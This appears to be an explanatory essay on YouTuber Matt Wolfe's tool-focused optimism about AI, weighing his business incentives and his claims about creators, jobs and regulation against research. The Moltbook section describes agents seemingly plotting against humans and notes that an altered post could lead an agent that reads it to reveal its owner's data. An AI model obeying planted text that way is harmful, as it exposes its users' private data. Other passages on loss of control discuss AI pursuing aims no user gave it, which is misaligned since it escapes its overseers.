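# Matt Wolfe's optimism about AI as a tool, and his reasons for it

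## Who Matt Wolfe is, what he publishes and who pays for it

Matt Wolfe is an American YouTuber who covers artificial intelligence for people who want to use it in their work. He also runs Future Tools, a website and newsletter about new AI products, and hosts The Next Wave, a podcast that the software company HubSpot produces. In all of these, he presents AI mainly as a way for creators and small businesses to do things they couldn't do before, and he advises people to learn it instead of resisting it. He makes his living from public interest in AI, and any assessment of his optimism should take that into account.

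### From marketing to AI

Wolfe's background is in online marketing. He described it to Joe Fier, his former business partner and podcast co-host, in *Matt Wolfe* (2025), a January episode of their old show, Hustle & Flowchart. In 2009 he posted his first YouTube video, which he remembers as a lesson on hiding affiliate links (links that earn a commission when a reader buys through them). The same year he launched a paid video course on WordPress, a program for building websites. He didn't take up video production seriously until around 2020. Wolfe pictures his career as a Venn diagram of marketing, video and AI, with AI added after he had spent years on the other two.

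Wolfe's focus on AI dates from about 2021. In a 2023 interview, Passionfroot's *AI and the future of the creator economy with Matt Wolfe*, he recalled making content about GPT-3, an early text generator from OpenAI, when hardly anyone seemed interested. Image generators such as Midjourney drew more attention during 2022, and his channel and website grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year. He told Passionfroot that he had "struggled" for twelve of his fourteen years as a creator and that AI had changed the last two. His own career is therefore part of his evidence, but it is an unusually favourable case because he started early, already had the other skills he needed, and made videos about the technology itself.

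Future Tools says it began as a spreadsheet of AI products that Wolfe compiled in late 2022. He opened the site with 80 of them and at first accepted nearly everything people submitted. The directory has since grown past 4,200 entries, but the company now puts more weight on news, reviews and a short list of recommendations. It says people stopped browsing directories and began asking AI assistants which tools to use, which means AI has disrupted part of Wolfe's own business.

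Wolfe publishes a lot. Future Tools' *Videos & Podcasts* lists a hundred items from 5 January to 19 July 2024. About three quarters are videos for his own channel, and the rest are podcast episodes and guest appearances. A year later he described a weekly routine of a live stream on Monday, a tutorial or other video on Wednesday, a news roundup on Friday and a short clip every day. He also posts on X. His podcast, The Next Wave, began in April 2024 with co-host Nathan Lands, who writes an AI newsletter. In an autumn 2025 episode on HubSpot's *The Next Wave* page, Wolfe said that he had slowed down on the YouTube news roundups and that the podcast could partly replace them.

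Wolfe's YouTube channel had 360,000 subscribers in 2023, according to Passionfroot. vidIQ's *Matt Wolfe YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) recorded 771,000 on 27 June 2025, and OutlierKit's *Matt Wolfe YouTube channel analysis* reported 977,000 in mid-2026, with 75.6 million total views. The latest count is 1.02 million on 3 October 2026, from CreatorDB's *Mr.Eflow* (2026), a profile under his online handle ("Eflow" is "Wolfe" spelled backwards). The newsletter has more than 250,000 subscribers and the website more than 60,000 visitors a month, according to the page where Future Tools sells advertising.

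### What kind of optimism this is

A few terms come up often in his subject. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most mental work, though researchers have no agreed test for it. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software and websites. Doom framing means presenting AI mainly as a threat of human extinction, loss of control or social collapse.

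Wolfe defined an agent for Fier as AI that "can use tools on your behalf". His example was a blog post about drones. With an ordinary chatbot, the user asks for the text, copies it into WordPress, goes to another program for a picture and uploads that too. An agent would research, write, illustrate and publish the post from a single request. Automation services such as Zapier could already link those steps in January 2025, but the user had to lay out the sequence in advance. Wolfe expected agents to choose the tools and the sequence themselves.

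"Tool-focused optimism" is a convenient name for Wolfe's stance, though not his own. The stance is that AI is mainly something people use to do more, and that its effects will be good on balance for those who learn it. In the same conversation, Wolfe described the small group who look at AI and think "this can actually change my life if I'm using it the right way". He contrasted them with a majority who think of cheating on homework and killer robots.

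Wolfe forecasts gains for people who learn to use AI, and does not promise that everyone will benefit. His optimism also leaves open whether people will be able to control future systems. Someone can agree that AI already saves a small business hours every week and still expect a system far more capable than its users to be dangerous. Calling AI a "tool" can obscure the difference between present use and what such a system would do, because a tool's user decides what happens, while an agent, by Wolfe's own account, makes some of the decisions itself.

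### How the business earns

Wolfe has been open about what YouTube's advertising pays. In early January 2025 he posted figures for three of his videos on X, and he went through them with Fier. A short vertical video with 3 million views had earned a little over $400 in about two months, or roughly 13 cents per thousand views. A long video with 1.2 million views had earned $13,500 in ten or eleven months, or $11.25 per thousand views, more than eighty times the short video's rate. A live stream from over a year earlier had made $1,900. Viewers of his streams can pay to make a question more prominent, and one of them simply gave him $200 that day. Wolfe said he had not expected to make any money from streaming and did it to talk with his audience.

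The figures for the two recorded videos cover only Google's advertising. Sponsorship appears to bring in much more, although the evidence is second-hand and not in Wolfe's own words. The show notes to an interview with him on 1of10 Media's *1of10 Podcast* give a peak of $750,000 in a single month and call bundled sponsorships the "core engine" of the business. (The episode's title presents that peak as his regular monthly income.) Video Highlight's *I Make $750K/Month With an AI YouTube Channel*, a machine-generated summary of the same interview, puts sponsorship at about 60% of revenue and attributes the record month to long-term deals as a brand ambassador. The scale is plausible. Forward Future, the company behind Matthew Berman's AI channel, which has some 600,000 subscribers, asks $24,250 for a 60-second sponsored segment. That is nearly twice what Wolfe's long video earned from advertising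 in most of a year.

Many of the sponsors sell AI or products built on it. CreatorDB's profile of Wolfe lists OpenAI, HubSpot, the web host Hostinger and the creative-software firms Recraft and Artlist. CreatorDB wrote the profile with AI assistance, and it contains at least one error. It describes Smooth Media as Wolfe's own company, when it is a separate firm that works with him on the newsletter and sponsorship. Smooth Media's co-founder, Kinsey, praises Wolfe as curious, optimistic and trustworthy in *Two years of building the future*, but he is promoting a business partner, so his praise is not independent evidence.

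HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, produces The Next Wave and runs adverts in it. In the episode *These AI Workflows 10x'd Our Productivity* (October 2024), one advert promotes HubSpot's new AI products, and the hosts twice bring up an agent project by HubSpot's co-founder Dharmesh Shah. HubSpot also lists the Future Tools newsletter in a network whose members it offers "financial capital, distribution, and resources to grow".

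Future Tools earns its own income by selling companies banners, places in the newsletter, and week-long listings at the top of the directory, with at most two such listings a week. It promises to label sponsors and never to let affiliate links change a ranking. The paid listings carry a label and are compatible with both promises, but they do give sponsors the most visible position on the page.

Wolfe also has two interests that are harder to measure: his investments in AI companies and his access to people in the industry. According to Video Highlight, he has invested in the image generator Leonardo AI, since sold to the design company Canva, and in the coding platforms Replit and Factory AI, among others. He travelled to many industry events in 2024 and told Fier that their real appeal was the contacts, including people at Meta he could now call on. He did not say who paid for the trips.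 The Future Tools website displays photographs of him interviewing Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

### Whether the income explains the optimism

Wolfe has financial reasons to sound optimistic about AI. He earns nothing from an affiliate link when he talks a reader out of buying. AI companies are unlikely to keep sponsoring a channel that tells people to stay away from AI, and executives can choose who interviews them. If the summary of his investments is accurate, he also gains when the companies he covers gain.

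Advertising from Google creates a different incentive, because Google pays for views whatever the mood of the video. Wolfe's titles from 2024 include "The Most Insane Week of AI News So Far This Year!" and "OpenAI is SERIOUSLY Concerning Me…". Titles are poor evidence of what he concludes, but these two suggest that alarm can attract viewers as well as excitement can. The incentive to be approving comes mostly from sponsors, affiliate sales and investments. Publishers can do without sponsors and affiliate sales. The Pragmatic Engineer, a technology newsletter with more than a million subscribers, accepts neither, on the ground that its independence is worth more.

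Wolfe rejects most of the tools people submit to him, though each refusal may lose him a commission or an advertiser, and this answers part of the objection. In October 2024 he told listeners of The Next Wave that he saw about a hundred new tools a day and approved around 1% of submissions. He said too many did the same thing and felt like "cheap low effort money grabs". Typically, the developer paid for access to somebody else's image generator, put a simple web page in front of it and charged $20 a month. He called other developers "absolutely delusional" about their products and gave the example of an AI tattoo designer at $10 a month, which a customer would need only once. His standard seems to have risen, since in 2023 he was adding four or five tools a day out of 100 to 120 submissions, or about 4%.

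He also criticizes larger companies. He told Fier that some of the AI gadgets at CES, the annual electronics fair in Las Vegas, did not need AI at all, and he mocked an electric bicycle with ChatGPT built in and a Qualcomm demonstration car that could generate pictures on its dashboard. On The Next Wave in autumn 2025, he said that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and might one day let a toilet paper brand pay to be the one its assistant orders. CreatorDB's 2026 profile lists OpenAI among his sponsors, so the remark evidently did not rule out a deal.

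Wolfe says he was making content about GPT-3 in 2021, when it attracted little interest and presumably little money, so sponsors did not create his enthusiasm, though they may well help to sustain it.

Wolfe's refusals and complaints are decent evidence that he will tell his audience not to buy something, but much weaker evidence that he would fairly consider the claim that AI as a whole does more harm than good. Turning away ninety-nine tools in a hundred is good business for a man who sells his judgement, since nobody needs a directory that admits everything. His complaints are also about copycat products, bad pricing and pointless features, and a person can reject nearly every AI product for such reasons and still be delighted with AI.

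Wolfe's financial incentives affect how far to take his word, but not whether his arguments are sound. He says he took about twenty minutes to build a small program that converts image files, using Cursor, an AI coding tool. A viewer can try the same thing, and the result will not depend on who sponsors the channel. But no demonstration can confirm his forecast that people who lose a job to AI may find one they like better. Listeners have to rely on his judgement and his choice of examples, so the money is a good reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell. The same caution applies to commentators who earn their living by warning about AI. Any distortion would come mostly from which tools he chooses to show and which failed businesses he never hears from, and a viewer could check every statement in a video without noticing it.

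## Why he thinks AI helps creators, small businesses and workers

Wolfe thinks AI lets people make things they lacked the skill or money to make, and makes it easier to start a business or side project. He expects the jobs it takes to be mostly ones people dislike. He also thinks that as synthetic content spreads, audiences will value creators more if they know they are real. He explained these views most fully in three conversations, in mid-2023, October 2024 and January 2025, when AI was much weaker than it is now.

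### Making things without the skills

Wolfe told Passionfroot in 2023 that he was "not a developer", but he had made a video game using ChatGPT and two image generators, Midjourney and Leonardo. It is a simple game in which a character runs along platforms collecting coins until it falls into lava. Wolfe spent about ten hours on it and put the code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and other people added guns and aliens. He said AI "gives them superpowers", referring to creators, and used himself as an example because he had made content for more than a decade without being able to produce good images.

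He divides the work of making his YouTube thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise a video, between himself and AI. In 2023 he would think of an image that suited the subject and use Midjourney to draw it. He then swapped in his own face using Stable Diffusion, an image generator he had trained on it. Finally, he added the text and any extra pictures himself in Canva, a design program. He called the result 90% AI.

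By October 2024 he was also using a service called Spotter, he said in The Next Wave's *These AI Workflows 10x'd Our Productivity (Q&A Special)* (2024). It drafts thumbnails in the style of his most popular ones, and the drafts include a bearded man who looks roughly like him. For titles, he gave the transcript of a finished video to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked for ideas. He told Fier in January 2025 that he had since automated this step with a small program he built in Cursor. He drags in the finished video, and the program transcribes it with OpenAI's Whisper model and uses a prompt to get title and thumbnail ideas. A few minutes later he has a text file with the transcript and the suggestions. The program replaced a subscription of about $30 a month.

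Wolfe still picks the subject, records the video, supplies the opinions and decides which suggestions are good. He also studies which titles and thumbnails are working on other channels. His "90%" therefore roughly measures how much of the picture came from a generator, and leaves out most of the judgement. A beginner can get the same suggestions from the same programs, but will not have Wolfe's years in marketing to help choose between them.

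The best evidence on whether AI raises output comes from programmers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for output to double within a year. The study measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the team has accepted. The company reached the target in the tenth month. A typical developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept rising with practice, while the share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. This supports Wolfe's advice to learn the tools by using them. But the conditions were close to a best case, because the company put no limit on spending for AI tools and developers chose when to start. The gains came mostly in newer projects and barely appeared in old code, which is encouraging for anyone starting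 a project from scratch.

Finished products increased much less than code did. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who adopted AI with similarly active developers from a year earlier. With the full range of AI tools, coding activity rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. People still had to review, test and launch what the AI had written.

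Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that extra AI output is a poor replacement for missing human work. For example, if AI output A and human effort H count equally at one stage of production, the stage's output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). When A and H are both 1, output is 1. If A then grows without limit while H stays at 1, output rises by only about 26%.

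Both groups of researchers studied people who could already program, but Wolfe's claim is mainly about people who can't. A percentage increase means little for people who start from zero. Wolfe's game is fair evidence that someone with almost no coding knowledge can now produce working software, but it doesn't show that many people will want to use it.

### Starting a business

Wolfe told Fier that "there is no better time in the history of humanity" to build a career of one's own. He suggested starting a weekly newsletter on a subject the writer enjoys. AI would gather and arrange the news, the writer would spend ten minutes adding opinions, and the work would take perhaps half an hour a week. He also suggested building a simple program that solves a common problem and charging $10 a month for it. A thousand customers would bring in $10,000 a month, which Wolfe guessed was more than his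 listeners earned in their "dead end" jobs. He advised them to keep those jobs until the new income exceeded their pay.

The hard part of this plan is finding the thousand customers, and Wolfe had explained earlier in the same conversation why AI might not help much with that. If everybody has tools that make them a world-class copywriter, he said, "that sort of devalues all of it across the board", and marketers will have to find another way to stand out. He added that scammers could produce equally convincing websites. His argument applies to small software products as much as to advertising copy. Future Tools illustrates the problem, since he was already turning away about 99% of submissions.

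Demirer and colleagues found the same difficulty in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of the apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether these apps are poor or customers need more time to discover them.

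Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports Demirer's advice that companies make their teams smaller and move people to the late stages where work piles up. This is somewhat encouraging for very small firms, since someone working alone has no colleagues to wait for. But that person must also do all the testing, selling and customer support, which are the parts of the work that AI has sped up least. Wolfe is right that starting has become easier, but his $10,000 a month is an example of what success would pay, not evidence of how often people succeed.

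### The jobs people dislike

On AI taking jobs, Wolfe told Fier, "I welcome it." He had noticed people complaining about their jobs at home, then worrying online that AI would take them. He thought AI would probably first take the jobs people hate, so losing one could be a "blessing in disguise" that pushes a person towards something better. He acknowledged that "jobs create income and you need that income to survive," and urged listeners to start building something else before they lost their jobs.

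His argument depends on AI mostly taking jobs people dislike, and on the people who lose those jobs finding work they prefer. Call centres are a good place to test both predictions. Staff turnover is high, at 30% to 45% a year in American contact centres, according to the consultancy WDGC in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, with a year-on-year drop in each of the last eight quarters. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove that chatbots caused it.

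Falling headcounts don't show what displaced workers did next, or whether they found jobs they prefer. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because call centres were, according to Revelio Labs, one of the surest routes into formal office work for people in poorer countries for more than a decade. Wolfe's argument doesn't consider that a job an American leaves within a year may be a good one in Manila.

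Manila has not lost those jobs so far. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that Philippine outsourcing, a wider industry that includes call centres, is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* also describes strong growth in overseas call centres. Employers may be moving some of the remaining work to cheaper countries even as the worldwide total falls. These figures count against predictions of sudden collapse, but they don't show that displaced workers are finding better jobs.

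High turnover also lets an employer shrink its staff without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that AI's effects on American employment may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. If so, many of the people who lose out are applicants, often young ones, who never had the job. Wolfe's consolation for people leaving work they hate offers little to those who can't get hired.

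His own examples also weaken his prediction about which jobs will go. He told Fier that a job lost to AI "probably wasn't the most skilled job in the world". Three months earlier, on The Next Wave, his examples of work that might disappear included preparing tax returns and searching old court cases for a legal argument, which both take years of training. AI replaces work it can do cheaply and well, whether or not people enjoy that work.

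For people who keep their jobs, AI may not remove the dull parts either. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 workers. AI made the staff more productive but did not reduce their work, and the researchers warned of pressure and burnout. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer had about twice as many code changes to review as before, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment.

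Wolfe also makes a broader argument from history. In October 2024 he said that ice sellers hated the refrigerator and painters hated the camera, but people always found new ways to be useful. That is a reasonable argument about societies over several decades, but it leaves out what happened to the ice sellers themselves. His co-host, Nathan Lands, who expects "major" job losses, replied that life in his small Alabama town changed dramatically when the factories left. The speed of the change also matters, and Wolfe devoted a February 2026 video, *The AI Wake-Up Call Everyone Needs Right Now!*, to how fast AI is moving.

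### Real people and synthetic video

Wolfe has predicted since 2023 that AI will make recognisable human creators more valuable. At the time, he accepted that some channels were doing well with AI scripts, synthetic voices and stock footage, but he thought this would stop working as more people copied them. By January 2025, his slogan for the alternative was "be a real person and don't be a dick." He told Fier that there were thousands of YouTube channels about AI, and that the most popular tended to have a person on camera. The few successful faceless channels had mostly started early.

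He made a more definite forecast in October 2024. Within about a year and a half, he said, YouTube would be full of videos that somebody had made by typing a prompt and uploading the result. The first few people to do this would profit, but viewers would soon realise they could generate such videos themselves. The deadline passed in spring 2026. Wolfe never said how many videos would count as a flood, so the forecast is hard to score, and by January 2025 he was already telling Fier that the junk had arrived. (He added that 90% of the internet was "crap" anyway.)

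Demirer and colleagues cite economists who have measured similar surges in supply in other markets. Reimers and Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Goldberg and Lam found that AI greatly increased the supply of pictures on a stock-image site and crowded out established sellers. Both results fit the direction of Wolfe's forecast. Video could still turn out differently, partly because YouTube can change which videos it recommends and pays for.

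The stock-image result also fits his claim about real people, because buyers of stock pictures rarely know or care who made them. A creator with a following has some protection that an anonymous illustrator lacks, but this mostly helps people who are already known, including Wolfe. Newcomers get the same powerful tools as everybody else and have to win attention in a much more crowded market. His claim about real people is therefore partly a reason to doubt his optimism about beginners.

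One of Wolfe's own habits also weakens the case. Spotter puts a notice on its draft thumbnails saying AI generated them. Wolfe said that when he really likes one, he removes the notice with an AI feature in Photoshop. The harm is small, since anyone who clicks gets a video by the real Wolfe. But he expects people to have more trouble telling what is real, and such notices are one of the few aids they have.

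### The artists behind the image generators

In October 2024, Wolfe said the makers of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had scraped millions of other people's images and "those people didn't get compensated". A user could ask for a picture in a particular artist's style and get something that looked just like that artist's work. He said the ethics of this bothered him, but he kept using the tools, reasoning that nobody can now undo the technology.

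The concession matters because Wolfe's favourite example depends on these programs. When he says AI gave him the ability to make striking thumbnails, part of that ability is the skill of illustrators who were paid nothing for it. The ability is still real, and it is valuable to a small business that could never have hired an artist. But a full account of who benefits has to include the artists, some of whom now compete with cheap imitations of their own work.

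AI image generators can turn out thousands of pictures a day for anyone who asks, and the crowding out that Goldberg and Lam found depends on that scale. A student who copies a painter's style can't do that, so the comparison with human artists, who also learn by studying other people's pictures without paying, only partly defends the companies. Paying for training images would answer much of the complaint without requiring anyone to give up the tools. Wolfe identified the unfairness in October 2024 but did not propose a remedy.

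### Work, income and lifespan in the long run

Wolfe's longer-range hopes include something like a remedy. Dylan Curious interviewed him and reports in an undated written summary, *Matt Wolfe Podcast*, that Wolfe imagines AI doing most traditional work while people follow their own interests. Wolfe reportedly thinks a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be difficult to introduce, and suggests that large companies may instead pay individuals for data to train their AI. The artists' experience is a poor precedent, since companies took what they needed and paid nothing. The summary gives no estimate of how much a person's data would earn, or any reason why it would be enough to live on.

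Wolfe has talked about people earning income from machines they own. On The Next Wave, he discussed Elon Musk's plan to sell self-driving taxis for about $30,000, which would earn money for their owners by carrying passengers. He doubted Musk's numbers and dates, and pointed out that buyers would first need to be able to afford the car. This is a serious problem for the idea of earning income from ownership, because people who live on their wages are the least likely to own the machines that replace them.

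His reported hopes for health are even greater. Dylan Curious writes that Wolfe expects AI to cure most ailments and puts the chance that his children will reach their 200th birthdays at 75% to 80%. Nobody has verifiably lived past 122. Curious's summary includes no calculation for the estimate, so the estimate is best read as a sign of how optimistic Wolfe is about AI.

These hopes are also hard to reconcile with his practical advice. He tells people to learn AI so that they can build something other people will pay for. If AI eventually does most of the work, that skill will lose much of its value too, and people's incomes will depend mainly on who owns the systems and how governments and companies share the proceeds.

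## Why he would adapt to AI, and what he says about danger and regulation

Wolfe thinks people should learn AI even if they dislike it, because they can't stop it. He made this argument in October 2024, after a listener asked on The Next Wave whether people who make things with AI had lost touch with the ethical and social problems it causes.

Wolfe said he didn't feel disconnected from those problems at all. He follows many critics of AI. Some people only swear at him on X, but he values those who answer his points with "counter points" and want a healthy debate. He said he tries to look at both sides in his videos, so when he covers a new video generator he explains why he likes it and what bothers him. He gave the example that artists weren't paid for the pictures used to train image generators.

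He said he uses the tools anyway because technology will progress whether or not its critics like it, and there is no "rewind button". Refusing to use it would put him in a "helpless position", he said, like trying to stop a moving train that would "plow right through me". He would rather "ride the train", so he learns the tools and builds them into his work.

This is good advice for someone worried about their own job. An illustrator who boycotts Midjourney doesn't win back the clients who now use it, and she may lose others to illustrators who work faster. Wolfe doesn't ask her to approve of how the companies got their training images, since he has doubts about that himself.

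But he assumes that people refuse AI to stop it, when many have other reasons. A novelist may avoid ChatGPT because she likes writing her own sentences. She may lose some income, but she isn't helpless, and she hasn't failed at anything she was trying to do. Wolfe's image also leaves out people who ride the train but want it to go slower. An accountant can use AI every day and still ask her senator to regulate the companies that make it.

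### Whether anyone can slow it down

The train image is about what one person can do, but the claim that technology will progress regardless is about what everybody could do together. A law on exhaust fumes can make a large difference to a city's air, even though one driver staying at home makes none.

In the same episode, Lands said no smart politician of either party would oppose AI, because America has to lead in it as it led in the internet, so "there's not going to be stopping AI." International competition is a better reason to expect continued progress than any one person's inability to stop it.

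Lands also appears to be the host who called himself something like an effective accelerationist, a supporter of the movement that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. The transcript doesn't name the speakers, but this one later mentions his childhood in small-town Alabama and his newsletter at lore.com. He added that some accelerationists get "a little too crazy" and ignore the consequences. Wolfe did not adopt the label. He predicted that AI will keep advancing but did not argue, as accelerationists do, that it should advance faster.

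He is right that nobody can rewind AI, at least for models that people have already downloaded. Future models are easier to control, because training the most capable ones takes months and a lot of money, and only a few companies, all known to governments, can do it. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. This showed that the government could restrict a new model, although the restrictions had ended by early July.

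In July 2026, The Rundown AI reported that staff at nearly a dozen AI companies, including two of Anthropic's co-founders, had signed a letter asking for an international effort to give governments and companies the option of slowing AI development. They were concerned that AI that improves other AI might advance too fast for people to understand or control, but they did not ask for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

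The Center for AI Safety reported that in June Anthropic had proposed that the AI industry slow down together. A company that slowed down alone might achieve very little, because its rivals could carry on and develop the same dangerous capabilities almost as soon. Wolfe's point about how little one person can do would then apply to a company as well.

Rules that applied to every company could do more. The main difficulty is Lands's point about competition, because an American law would not bind Chinese companies. The two governments would have to reach an agreement, or America would have to accept a smaller lead. Neither is certain, but both depend on political decisions that people can influence.

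### Extinction, loss of control and a pause

Wolfe has said little about whether AI could cause human extinction or escape human control. The October 2024 episode includes a remark about doom that is probably his, judging by the order in which the hosts speak. While discussing whether people who lose their jobs will find new ways to be useful, he said he saw no value in "feeling like, oh, no, the sky is falling," and that the pessimistic side "just feels like hell to me." This explains why he prefers to be optimistic, but he doesn't estimate any risk. The unpleasantness of a prediction is not evidence that it is false, and while ignoring a danger may be sensible for someone who can do nothing about it, it is a bad policy for someone who can.

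Wolfe is generally willing to answer speculative questions. According to Dylan Curious, he put the chance that we live in a simulation at 50% and the chance that humans are alone in the universe near zero. Curious's summary includes no estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, but it is short, and the subject may not have come up.

The summary's passage on bias comes closest to discussing alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Wolfe reportedly thinks removing bias from AI is nearly impossible because biases are so personal, and suggests that people may instead get assistants that reflect their own views and needs. Such an assistant could work well for planning meals or writing emails, but it would be dangerous if the user wanted help with a cyberattack. The idea also doesn't address the possibility that an AI system might pursue aims that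 no user gave it.

Wolfe does not deny in any of this that AI could be catastrophic. He clearly dislikes gloomy predictions, and he has little reason to discuss extinction on a channel about software for creators and small businesses, so someone who took the risk seriously could leave the same record. In the October 2024 discussion, he also took no position on pausing AI. His remark that there is no going back suggests that he would doubt a pause could work, but he was explaining his own choice to use AI, not answering a proposal for governments to limit it.

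By September 2026 the subject was much harder to avoid. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, posted about resigning. Millions of people discovered that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. These numbers are personal judgements that can't be checked against past cases. But many of the people making them know the technology well, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the worry as doom framing by outsiders.

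A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could agree with Wolfe that AI will probably turn out well and still think the risk far too high to accept without strong precautions. Wolfe's optimism about the likely outcome therefore doesn't settle how cautious people should be.

### Moltbook

In February 2026, The Next Wave covered Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which the agents appeared to be plotting against people. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht had launched it in late January. The episode had an alarming title, but according to its show notes, humans were mostly behind the bots. The discussion also included security risks. The title and notes indicate how the show presented the story, but they are not evidence of what Wolfe believed.

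Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, described posts about a religion called Crustafarianism and about overthrowing humans. Elon Musk said the site marked the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI might surpass human intelligence. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was less surprised. He pointed out that the models had learned from Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an agent asked to post on such a site would naturally write something similar.

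The site listed more than 1.6 million agents, but researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, or roughly 94 agents per owner. Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had told his agent to register a million users. If the total includes those accounts, they make up more than half of it.

These figures show that the site had far fewer independent participants than it seemed. They don't show that people wrote most of the posts, because one person can own many agents that write posts on their own. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, thought that people had probably written some posts and agents others, sometimes on topics their owners had chosen. Nagli said there was no way to check whether a post came from an agent or a person. The show notes were therefore right to encourage scepticism,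 but nobody had established how much of the writing was human.

Nagli found security flaws that let him pose as any agent, edit any post, and read private messages and users' email addresses. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that works on the user's own computer and can open its files. Someone who altered a post might be able to make an agent that read it reveal its owner's data, even if no agent was rebelling.

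Schlicht built the site with his agent's help, describing what he wanted and leaving much of the coding to AI. Wolfe recommends this method to people who can't program, and it carries little risk for something like his own image converter. Nagli said people who build this way "just want it to work," but a website that stores other people's messages needs someone who understands security.

Moltbook is weak evidence either way about whether AI agents will try to overthrow people. Stewart noted that AI companies openly aim to build agents that could do anything a person can do, but better, and that they are making progress. People faked some of the posts on Moltbook in 2026, but that would be little comfort if such agents became hard to control.

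### California's SB 1047

In July 2024, Wolfe and Lands discussed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Their guest was Anjney Midha, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), who was campaigning against the bill. The description of the episode, The Next Wave's *SB 1047*, lists the objections that the bill might drive AI companies out of California, favour large firms over small ones and weaken America's lead. Midha also promoted StopSB1047.com, a website for organizing opposition.

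According to a16z, the bill would have required developers to certify before training a model that it would not provide "hazardous capabilities". A new state agency, funded by fees and fines on developers, would have enforced the rules, and anyone who misrepresented a model to the agency could have been jailed for perjury. a16z invests in AI companies, so it had an obvious interest in defeating the bill. Its objections could still be right, but listeners needed to hear from the other side too.

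80,000 Hours interviewed Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill. One answer in the interview is that developers could already be liable for harm they cause, since the common law doesn't excuse anyone just because a computer was involved. Supporters could also point out that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, which is beyond nearly every startup. Opponents fairly replied that many startups build on models that larger companies release for free, and that those companies might release fewer if they feared being sued. The argument was largely about the bill's effect on these free models, which the training-cost limit doesn't resolve.

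Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Lawfare discusses what the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, learned from the defeat before he introduced a related bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It is milder than SB 1047, so it doesn't test Midha's prediction that companies would leave.

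The description doesn't include Wolfe's opinion of SB 1047. It lists no supporter of the bill, so this episode appears to have fallen short of the standard of looking at both sides that he set himself three months later. The campaign also fits poorly with his train argument, because a website like StopSB1047.com is useful only if many people, each with little power, can change what a government does about AI. Supporters of regulation can organize in the same way, and a host with a large audience could help either group.

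### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Wolfe returned to the government's role in March 2026, in an episode with Joe Fier about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Brookings Institution, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum on 24 February, with a deadline at the end of that week. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, which can cause a company to lose defence work.

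The episode's description on The Next Wave mentions "AI accountability" and the use of AI in military operations. The hosts also tested Google's new image generator and discussed an AI assistant at Burger King. The description doesn't reveal whether Wolfe sided with Anthropic or the government, but it shows that he was willing to discuss AI as a matter of state power as well as its use for thumbnails and infographics.

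The dispute is difficult for anyone who sees AI mainly as a tool. Wolfe's usual examples involve people using AI for their own work, so giving the user more control seems clearly good. In this case the user was an army, and the people most at risk were those it might watch or attack. Anthropic was also trying to limit what its customer could do, while a company that sells hammers can't control how they are used after the sale.

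## Whether his view changed as AI became more capable

Wolfe's advice about AI seems to have stayed the same from 2024 to late 2026. He may have come to expect powerful AI sooner or to think AI more dangerous, but too few dated statements are available to tell.

Wolfe's statements include no dated reversal as clear as that of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and AI researcher. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

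### His forecasts in 2024 and 2025

None of the 2023 statements quoted earlier includes a date for AGI, so the comparison starts in October 2024. On The Next Wave, Lands imagined that in three years or so the best AI might cost $10,000 a month and be like hiring twenty employees. Wolfe thought AGI was "probably a little bit farther out" than three years. The speaker is almost certainly Wolfe, because he goes on to discuss the products people submit to Future Tools.

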